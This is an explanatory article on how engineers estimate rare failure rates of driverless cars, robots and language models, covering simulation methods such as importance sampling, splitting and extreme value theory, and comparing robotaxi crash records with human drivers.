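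Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall probability of failure as a sum over types of scenario, each weighted by its real-world frequency, as in the EU guidance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also weights each type by crash severity, so the sum estimates residual risk. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the developer assumed, that scenario's contribution is ten times the developer's estimate. If each of a hundred types of scenario contributes at most 1 in 100 million, the total is at most 1 in a million.

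Many developers instead stop testing once they have covered a chosen share of the possible scenarios. Zhao and colleagues object that coverage does not give a probability of failure. A car can pass a test in every category of scenario and still fail often in one of them, and the boundaries between categories are partly arbitrary.

Scenario testing also does not always find dangerous faults faster than ordinary driving. Suppose a developer divides its tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and the car has one fault that appears in only one type. If that type makes up 1 in 10,000 real scenarios, it comes up 100 times as often in the developer's tests as in ordinary driving. But if it makes up a fifth of real scenarios, it comes up 20 times as often in ordinary driving as in the tests. Ordinary driving also tends to reveal the faults that matter most in use, whereas a search for difficult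 situations may find many situations that would almost never occur.

The method still requires many tests even where it works well. Staging 30,000 encounters with a pedestrian on a test track would be slow and expensive, so developers simulate most of them on computers.

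## Can simulation find failures too rare to observe?

Simulation can reveal failures too rare to appear in road or factory tests, and engineers can use it to estimate how often those failures will happen. If they make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correct the estimate for that change, they may need thousands of times fewer runs. But the result depends on the simulator, and a cause of failure that its programmers left out will not appear no matter how many runs engineers do.

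### Why plain simulation is slow

The simplest method is to run the simulator many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures. If each run fails with a small probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and chance moves that count up or down by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes

n ≈ 100/p runs,

which is enough to see about 100 failures. For a household robot with 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, that means a billion simulated hours. A thousand copies of a simulator that runs two and a half times faster than real time would need 46 years, and would spend nearly all of them on hours in which nothing goes wrong.

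### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers make dangerous situations more common than they really are, and give each failure less weight to compensate. If a situation x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulator, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed.

Suppose a robot falls half the time when it carries a heavy load across a wet floor, and never otherwise. One run in 1,000 has a wet floor and, independently, one in 1,000 has a heavy load. The true probability of a fall is 5 × 10^-7 per run, so plain simulation would need 200 million runs for 10% precision. Suppose the testers instead wet the floor in half the runs and, independently, give the robot a heavy load in half. About one run in eight now ends in a fall, and each fall has a weight of (0.001/0.5)^2, or 4 × 10^-6. If 125 of 1,000 runs end in a fall, the estimate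 is 125 × 4 × 10^-6 / 1,000 = 5 × 10^-7, which matches the true probability. About 700 runs would be enough for 10% precision.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the testers make the wrong situations common. Suppose the robot also trips over a loose cable when the floor is dry and the load is light, and one run in 100,000 has such a cable. The true probability of a fall is then about 10^-5, but only a quarter of the testers' runs have a dry floor and a light load. In 399 out of 400 experiments of 1,000 runs, the robot will never meet a cable under those conditions, and the estimate will be about 20 times too low. In the remaining experiment, a single fall will push the estimate up to 4 in 1,000. The estimates average to the true probability over many experiments, but testers who run only one will almost certainly get the low estimate and see nothing in their results to warn them.

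### Splitting

Another approach reaches a rare failure through a series of more common stages. Suppose that a humanoid falls in one run in a million, and that it always leans further and further before it falls. Testers choose six stages, the last of which is the fall itself, so that one run in ten reaches the first stage and one in ten of those goes on to each following stage. They start 1,000 runs and keep the 100 or so that reach the first stage. They then copy these until they have 1,000 again, and continue each copy with new random disturbances. After six rounds, they multiply the shares that advanced:

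P(fall) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(stage 6 given stage 5) = (1/10)^6.

With 1,000 runs per round, the error is about 23% at best. Reducing it to 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total, compared with 100 million for plain simulation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes an adaptive version in which the algorithm sets each stage from the scores of the current runs.

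Splitting needs a score that rises as failure approaches, such as the robot's angle of lean. If the robot's computer crashes while the robot is standing upright, no run gets closer to failure than any other before the crash, so the method loses its advantage.

### Finding a failure without knowing its rate

Adaptive stress testing lets a learning algorithm choose the disturbances. Researchers developed it to test software that prevents aircraft collisions, and Koren and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in 2018. At each step, the algorithm picks disturbances such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a reward if the car crashes and a penalty for each disturbance that would be unlikely in reality. Over many attempts, it learns to cause crashes through the most likely chain of events it can find.

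Searching for failures in simulation gives developers failures to fix, but not a failure rate. If an algorithm that tries to cause crashes succeeds once in 100 attempts, that doesn't mean a car in ordinary traffic would crash once in 100 trips. When a search stops finding new failures, that is also only weak evidence that none are left. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that learned searches tend to exploit failures they have already found and leave many possible situations unexplored. To address this, their algorithm tracks how often it has sampled each situation, but they demonstrated it only in a simple grid world.

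Failures found in simulation can be artificial. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight cars nearest to a simulated driverless car and rewarded it only for crashes. In one crash, a car cut in from the front right, another changed lanes from behind and a third accelerated, so that together they surrounded the driverless car. Human drivers would very rarely do this by chance, so developers need to know the probability of such a crash to judge how much it matters.

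### Dense reinforcement learning

The main part of the study estimated a crash rate by combining a learned search with importance sampling. The simulated cars normally drove as people did in recorded traffic, but at selected moments, one nearby car made a dangerous move with a probability that a neural network had learned. Feng and colleagues then weighted each crash by how likely the same events would have been in ordinary traffic.

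Training such a network is difficult because almost all driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. The researchers therefore deleted the uneventful moments and joined the dangerous ones together, which is why they called the method "dense". In the experiment with eight cars, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A standard learning algorithm that used all the data failed to learn to cause crashes.

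The table compares how many drives it took in each kind of traffic to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. The real car ran the open-source driving software Autoware on test tracks while virtual cars drove around it.

| Test | Drives in ordinary traffic | Drives in adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
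| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The researchers also ran 234 million ordinary drives on the simulated highway as a check. At the measured rate of 1.58 × 10^-7 per drive, these contained about 37 crashes, while 3.15 million adversarial drives contained about 10,000. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the adversarial traffic, but the number of drives needed fell only 2,100-fold because some crashes had much larger weights than others, which increased the uncertainty.

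In one version of the training, the network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling. Crashes became more and more frequent, but the weighted estimate came out too low. An adversary that causes many crashes may be causing the wrong ones, as in the example of the wet floor and the cable.

### Tests since 2025

Members of the same group have since built these methods into a proposed independent safety test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine the adversarial traffic with a test of basic driving skills. They cite a finding that more than 90% of driverless car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand, so searching only for unusual situations could miss most crashes.

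*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent version of Autoware passed only 6 of 14 skills in simulation. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10^-3 per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The adversarial traffic also exposed faults nobody had been looking for, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

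A car this unsafe hardly needs a special method, because plain simulation could measure its crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, plain simulation would need 33 million miles, and many more to measure its death rate, so the special method's advantage over plain simulation grows as cars become safer.

The approach treats the car as a black box, so it suits robots that run on learned policies, which are neural networks trained to turn sensor readings directly into movements. Engineers can't inspect such a policy line by line as they could an ordinary program. On the test track, Liu and colleagues tested two skills of a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which relies heavily on neural networks, and it passed both. These results show that the test is feasible but don't provide a crash rate. In the simulated skill tests, each case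 ran three times, and one collision meant failure. A car that crashes in a given situation 10% of the time would still pass all three runs 73% of the time.

Extending the method to household robots would require data on how often they encounter each situation, because importance sampling needs the real probabilities. In traffic research, recordings of many thousands of drivers provide these probabilities for common maneuvers. Far less is known about how often children, pets and cables end up in front of a robot at home.

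### Extrapolating from near misses

Safety engineers can use extreme value theory to estimate the rate of a failure that has not happened even in simulation. Its central result is that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few types of probability distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record. Safety engineers can apply it to near misses, measured for example by the smallest gap between a robot and a person, or by time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed.

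The usual method is to choose a threshold and study only the cases beyond it. If y is how far a case goes past the threshold, the standard formula for the tail, called the generalized Pareto distribution, is

P(going at least y past the threshold) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). When ξ is positive, the tail is heavier, so extreme values are more common. When ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite value, and larger values have zero probability.

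Suppose that a household robot passes people 100,000 times and comes closer than 20 centimeters in 100 of those passes. On average, those near misses go 3 centimeters past the threshold, leaving a gap of 17. Contact lies 20 centimeters past it. The four curves below all have the same average, but they give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | Probability of contact per pass | Contacts in a billion passes |
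|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 135,000 | 7,400 |
| 0 | 1 in 790,000 | 1,300 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 11 million | 90 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.1, so an engineer whose best estimate of the shape was zero could not confidently rule out any of these rows. The last row would mean that the robot never comes closer than 2 centimeters to anyone. More near misses would narrow the range, but loosening the definition of a near miss to get them would add cases that may not follow the tail's shape.

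Near misses and contacts can also have different causes. If the robot sees people and stops a little late, the gaps help estimate how often it will stop much too late. But if it hits people only when its camera freezes, thousands of close but controlled passes are almost no help in estimating how often it will hit someone.

### Rare outputs of language models

Some robots now use language models to turn spoken requests into plans of action. A model that almost always gives a safe plan may occasionally give a dangerous one, and researchers trying to measure how often this happens face the same problem as those who test cars.

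Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known answers. They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random text, and measured how often a given token (a word or piece of a word) was the model's top choice for what comes next. They calculated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random samples for each combination of model and text type, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

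Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the token, gave the best estimates. A second approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and extrapolated to the rare output. Its estimates were worse, and a version that assumed a bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer every time. But searching can't always work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that nobody can practically reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular output would be practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random.

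Wu and Hilton also adjusted the importance sampling estimates, which were often zero because the method found no triggering input. They used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown for a deployed model. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without this adjustment and applied splitting to the model's internal activity. Their estimates were usually less biased than those of the best earlier extrapolation method, which tended to give probabilities that were too high, but the errors varied more from token to token. A cautious safety assessor might still prefer the extrapolation method because it tends to overestimate. The new method's worst underestimates came from assuming the wrong tail for the distribution of internal activity.

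In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues applied extreme value theory to larger models. A model can answer a question harmfully one time and refuse it the next, so each question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers measured this probability for up to 1,000 questions, fitted a tail to the ten highest values, and predicted the highest value among as many as 90,000 questions. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

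Jones and colleagues also compared this tail with a log-normal curve fitted to all the questions. They used both to predict how often questions would exceed a level of risk that no question in the test had exceeded. The forecasts from the fitted tail were wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, and those from the log-normal curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The log-normal curve described typical questions, which contain little information about the few dangerous ones. They did not test forecasts for users who ask different kinds of questions after release, or for deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test.

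Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal activity of language models to make harmful answers more common, then weighted the results to recover the original models' rates. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original models. They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. They had another model rephrase each question 25 times, without trying to trick the tested models. For one question, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

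If a robot's planner were equally sensitive, its failure rate would depend on how its owners phrase their requests. Angell and colleagues also relied on an AI judge to recognize harmful answers, and any harm it missed would lower the estimate. A robot's plan may be harder to judge than an answer, because "put the pan on the stove" is harmless or dangerous depending on what is already on the stove.

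### What the simulator leaves out

All these methods reduce the error from having too few runs, but they don't fix errors in the simulator. If the testers are wrong about how often floors are wet, running the simulation a million more times would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar error at a roundabout. A crash can happen when one car is circling and another fails to give way. If the simulated cars keep more distance from each other than real ones do, they crash less often, and a driverless car in the same simulator looks safer than it is. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) says simulated emergencies can mislead if people behave unrealistically, vehicles move unrealistically, or the mix of situations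 is wrong. It proposes using records of real crashes to guide the simulation.

A simulation may also leave out some causes of failure entirely. In the study by Feng and colleagues, traffic varied only in road layout and vehicle movement, so the test would not have caught a driverless car that fails in heavy rain. They note that a complete test would also cover weather, road signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, and digital information.

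### Checking the simulator against the road

Developers can answer part of this objection by comparing simulated results with real ones. Yan and colleagues used roadside sensors to record traffic at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that has one of the highest crash rates in the state, and then simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic there. The simulated crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 in reality. They had tuned the simulator to reproduce the real rate and types of crashes, so the close match is only limited evidence of its accuracy. Better evidence is that it also matched the severity of crashes and the distribution of near misses, measured by how soon one car enters a spot that another has just left.

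In the 2026 tests, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the simulation covered a small test site with its own roads, while the records covered the whole state. Liu and colleagues also had no real traffic data from the site to compare with the simulated speeds and waiting times.

Both comparisons test whether simulated people crash as often as real people. A driverless car can also fail because its sensors miss something, and even a perfect model of human drivers would not reveal that. Track tests that put a real car in virtual traffic include its brakes and steering, but they do not test how well its sensors detect real vehicles. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers still lack rigorous methods for measuring how realistic a simulator is and for adjusting the risk estimate for any shortfall.

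Road data can also limit the rate of dangerous failures that the simulator leaves out, but showing that this rate is very low takes a huge amount of driving, as it does in real testing. Suppose a manufacturer reviews ten million hours of real operation and finds no dangerous failure with a cause that is missing from its simulator. By the rule of three, such failures happen at a rate below 3 × 10^-7 per hour. Even if the simulated rate of all other dangerous failures is 10^-9 per hour, the manufacturer can only claim that the total rate is below about 3 × 10^-7 per hour.

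A manufacturer could support a lower estimate of the failure rate by looking for situations missing from its simulator instead of failures. Such situations are more common than failures because most of them end harmlessly. If none appears in three million hours, they occur less than once in a million hours. If only one in 1,000 of them led to a dangerous failure, the rate of those failures would be below 10^-9 per hour. But the manufacturer would have no data to support the figure of one in 1,000, because it concerns situations that nobody has yet seen.

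## What do the records of deployed robots show?

Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented robots in public use, and they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets. Records for other machines are much weaker. Other robotaxi companies in the United States must report their crashes but not their miles. Industrial and surgical robots have long injury records but only rough counts of use, and the record for humanoids is little more than a few publicized incidents.

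| Machines and period | Events | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 3 crashes with a serious injury or death | 271.3 million driverless miles | 0.01 per million miles (human benchmark: 0.21) |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | About 180 crashes with any injury | 271.3 million driverless miles | 0.67 per million miles (human benchmark: 3.77) |
| Waymo, 2021–2024 | 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police | 50 million driverless miles | 1.28 per million miles (human drivers: 4.06) |
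| Zoox in California, January to early October 2026 | 18 reported crashes | Not published | Unknown |
| Stationary robots in US workplaces, 2015–2022 | 54 accidents with severe injuries | Roughly 2.4 million robot-years | About 2 per 100,000 robot-years |
| Surgical robots in the US, 2007–2013 | Reports of injury or death | Estimated number of procedures | 83 per 100,000 procedures |
| Humanoids | A few publicized incidents | Unknown | Unknown |

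Nobody can rank these machines by their rates, because a mile, a year of factory work and an operation are different amounts of exposure, and each record has its own threshold for counting an event.

### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a fleet's record includes every crash that involves one of its cars. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look over 70% worse than it is.

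Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. If human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average three per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages, although crashes are more common late at night. Neither the robotaxi data nor the human benchmark includes much driving in snow.

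NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

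Waymo counts a crash in its most severe category if the police recorded a death or an "incapacitating" injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. Its published percentages imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If Waymo cannot get a police report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown" in this category, so the count could rise later.

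The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only three crashes. Waymo computes exact intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events. For three crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, and even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human benchmark. The interval accounts only for chance, not for an error in the benchmark or a crash with the wrong severity code.

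Later crashes show how quickly such a small count can change. In September 2026, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo that was slowing to yield, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces Waymo's federal report. In a similar Machine Record report from Atlanta in October, two people in a speeding car said they were seriously injured. In November, an oncoming car in Phoenix hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection and pushed it into another Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that one person had life-threatening injuries.

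If police records confirm the injuries, these three crashes will add four Waymo vehicles to the three already counted, because the Phoenix crash involved two. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At the benchmark rate, human drivers covering the same distance over the same eleven weeks would add about nine vehicles. There may have been other serious crashes since June, so it is too early to calculate a new rate.

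### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The *Los Angeles Times* article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) described three deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first death was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, when a Tesla traveling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

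Crash data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, allow a rough check of Waymo's statement. In the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is about twice the national death rate used in *Driving to Safety*, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver.) At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by the end of June 2026. By the *Los Angeles Times* account, they were in two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

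Fault makes little difference to this calculation, because the human figure also includes drivers hit by someone else. But it matters when using the deaths to judge the machine. A car hit at 95 miles per hour while waiting at a red light has not malfunctioned, and better software probably would not have prevented the crash.

### An independent count

Much of the evidence about Waymo comes from the company or its research partners, and Quartz reported that critics have called for more independent studies. IIHS published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read the narratives of robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They coded the cases by majority and discussed those on which they disagreed.

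Researchers started with 977 separate incidents involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded about a quarter, for example because a person was driving or the car had only run over debris. They judged that people would or might have reported 159 (22%) of the remaining 736. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas.

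Waymo's cars were in 64 of these crashes, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, and Teoh and colleagues put the 95% interval for the reduction at 60% to 75%. Waymo points out that the precision of the comparison depends on the smaller group, which here is its own 50 million miles and not the 222 billion driven by humans. Another trillion miles of human driving would hardly narrow the interval.

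The sample becomes too small when divided by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is too wide a range to show whether Austin was more dangerous for Waymo's cars than other cities.

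The two methods differ more in San Francisco. Before the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, nearly the same as the IIHS figures. In San Francisco it is about 4.6, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. If Waymo had used the IIHS figure there, with the same correction, its injury crash rate in San Francisco would be 64% lower than the human rate instead of 90% lower.

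Most of the difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues could not separate the city from the wider urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The higher benchmark seems closer to a fair comparison, but the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on how well that weighting works.

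### Empty cars

When a robotaxi crashes between trips, nobody is inside to be injured. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their crash sample were empty. Of the crashes involving an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes involving an occupied one.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty robotaxis contribute to the lower injury rate in driverless crashes. Among driverless crashes severe enough to compare with police data, 44% injured someone when the robotaxi had people in it, and 14% did when it was empty. Overall, 28% of these driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in injury rates. Occupied robotaxis may travel different routes at different times from empty ones, so this estimate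 does not isolate the effect of occupancy.

These figures allow a rough test of Waymo's result under less favorable assumptions. If its empty cars had injured people as often per crash as its occupied ones, its injury crashes would be about 1.56 times as common, or 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below the benchmark. If the correction for unreported human crashes were also removed, the rate would be about 59% below the benchmark.

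In reply to the criticism that empty seats lower its injury rate, Waymo says that its injury figures include people outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82% lower than the benchmark. Fewer injuries because of empty seats still benefit the public, as Teoh and colleagues note, but extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit. An estimate of how safe a ride is for a passenger should leave out the miles driven empty.

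### Kinds of crashes

Waymo's data and the independent studies both show that robotaxis rarely cause the crashes typical of inattentive drivers. Waymo reports 2 injury crashes that involved only a Waymo vehicle, compared with 72 expected, and 15 injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections, compared with 404 expected. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

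Jang used rear-end crashes to compare drivers without knowing their mileage. If a car's chance of being struck depends mostly on how much it is driven, the number of struck cars can stand in for mileage. Human drivers strike other cars as often as other cars strike them, so their ratio of striking to being struck is 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12, so they were hit about eight times for each time they hit another car.

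The mileage data suggest that Waymo's robotaxis do not brake so abruptly that people run into them more often. If they did, this ratio would be misleading. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did.

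The studies are less clear about cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's longer record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected. The larger count is better evidence, especially since robotaxi companies had to report even minor contact with a cyclist, which human drivers often don't.

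### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that operate automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. For example, after a Waymo struck a child near a school on January 23, 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed its formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA designed the reporting system mainly to find defects. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not their mileage or whether a person was supervising.

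NHTSA's reporting order at first covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. On June 16, 2025, NHTSA set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. A change like this can lower the reported crash rate without making the vehicles safer. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, a period that includes the rule change. In the IIHS study, which applied one standard throughout, the rate fell only from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and chance alone could explain that difference.

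Analysts can also misread the database's codes. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, which stopped driverless service in 2023, entered "remote". Jang found that a search for "none" from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because a robotaxi company may tow a car whose only damage is to a sensor. In 791 crashes only the robotaxi was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was, although the robotaxi was usually the one hit.

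The companies write the crash narratives and can redact them. Jang used a language model to identify from the narratives which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage locations in the same reports indicated that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. The narratives also omitted the injury in 18 of 241 crashes for which the company had recorded one elsewhere on the form. A researcher who relies on the narratives alone will therefore undercount injuries and understate the robotaxi's role in causing them, though these gaps do not prove that companies hide crashes.

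Even with a complete list of crashes, a crash rate is accurate only if the miles cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, which looks similar to the human crash rate. But the incidents came from many places and included near misses and software problems, while the miles came only from California. The paper includes a warning about this mismatch. Counting incidents outside California without the miles driven there makes the rate too high, and missing incidents would make it too low, so the true rate could be above or below 1.67.

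### Other robotaxi companies

None of Waymo's competitors in the United States publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison. Amazon's Zoox had 18 crashes in California from January to early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles its cars drove. Even that rate would not be comparable with Waymo's injury rate, because reported crashes include those that caused only minor damage.

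Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. It also publishes crash figures for customers who use its Full Self-Driving software, but those drivers must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figures reflect the combined performance of driver and software. A low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that drivers catch them. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not.

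Baidu's Apollo Go operates in China, outside NHTSA's reporting system, so the American database has no comparable crash count for it. Its best-known failure is the mass stoppage in Wuhan, but one outage isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's results can't be used to estimate those of its competitors, which use different sensors and software and operate in different conditions. Jang's method, which doesn't require mileage data, covers several companies. With the largest operator excluded, the ratio for rear-end crashes was still only 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, and much of the remaining data came from Cruise.

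### Dangers that are not crashes

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of Waymo's cars had driven into an active construction zone on US 101, and the next day another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, the second such halt of the year.

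Waymo's reply and the department's decision are compatible. A car that drives past road workers without hitting them adds nothing to the crash rate, but if it does so often enough, it will eventually hit one. A freeway crash would also not have changed the comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The department's order did not affect Waymo's service on city streets (*Los Angeles Times*, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026), where the evidence is strongest.

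Crash data also leave out most cases in which a robotaxi blocks traffic or passes a stopped school bus. Some safety advocates consider the published data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*). Waymo does count a crash if another vehicle runs into one of its stopped cars. But its comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if it may have contributed. This makes the comparison fair, because police data on human drivers exclude those crashes too. Crash databases would also omit a patient's death after a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance.

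### Industrial robots

Factory robots have been used much longer than robotaxis, but their injury records are less precise. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched federal records of workplace deaths and found 41 involving robots over 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78%, a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of these workers were maintaining the robot. The search relied on keywords, so it would have missed any death whose record did not describe the machine as a robot.

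In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Employers must tell OSHA when an injury at work leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg fractures.

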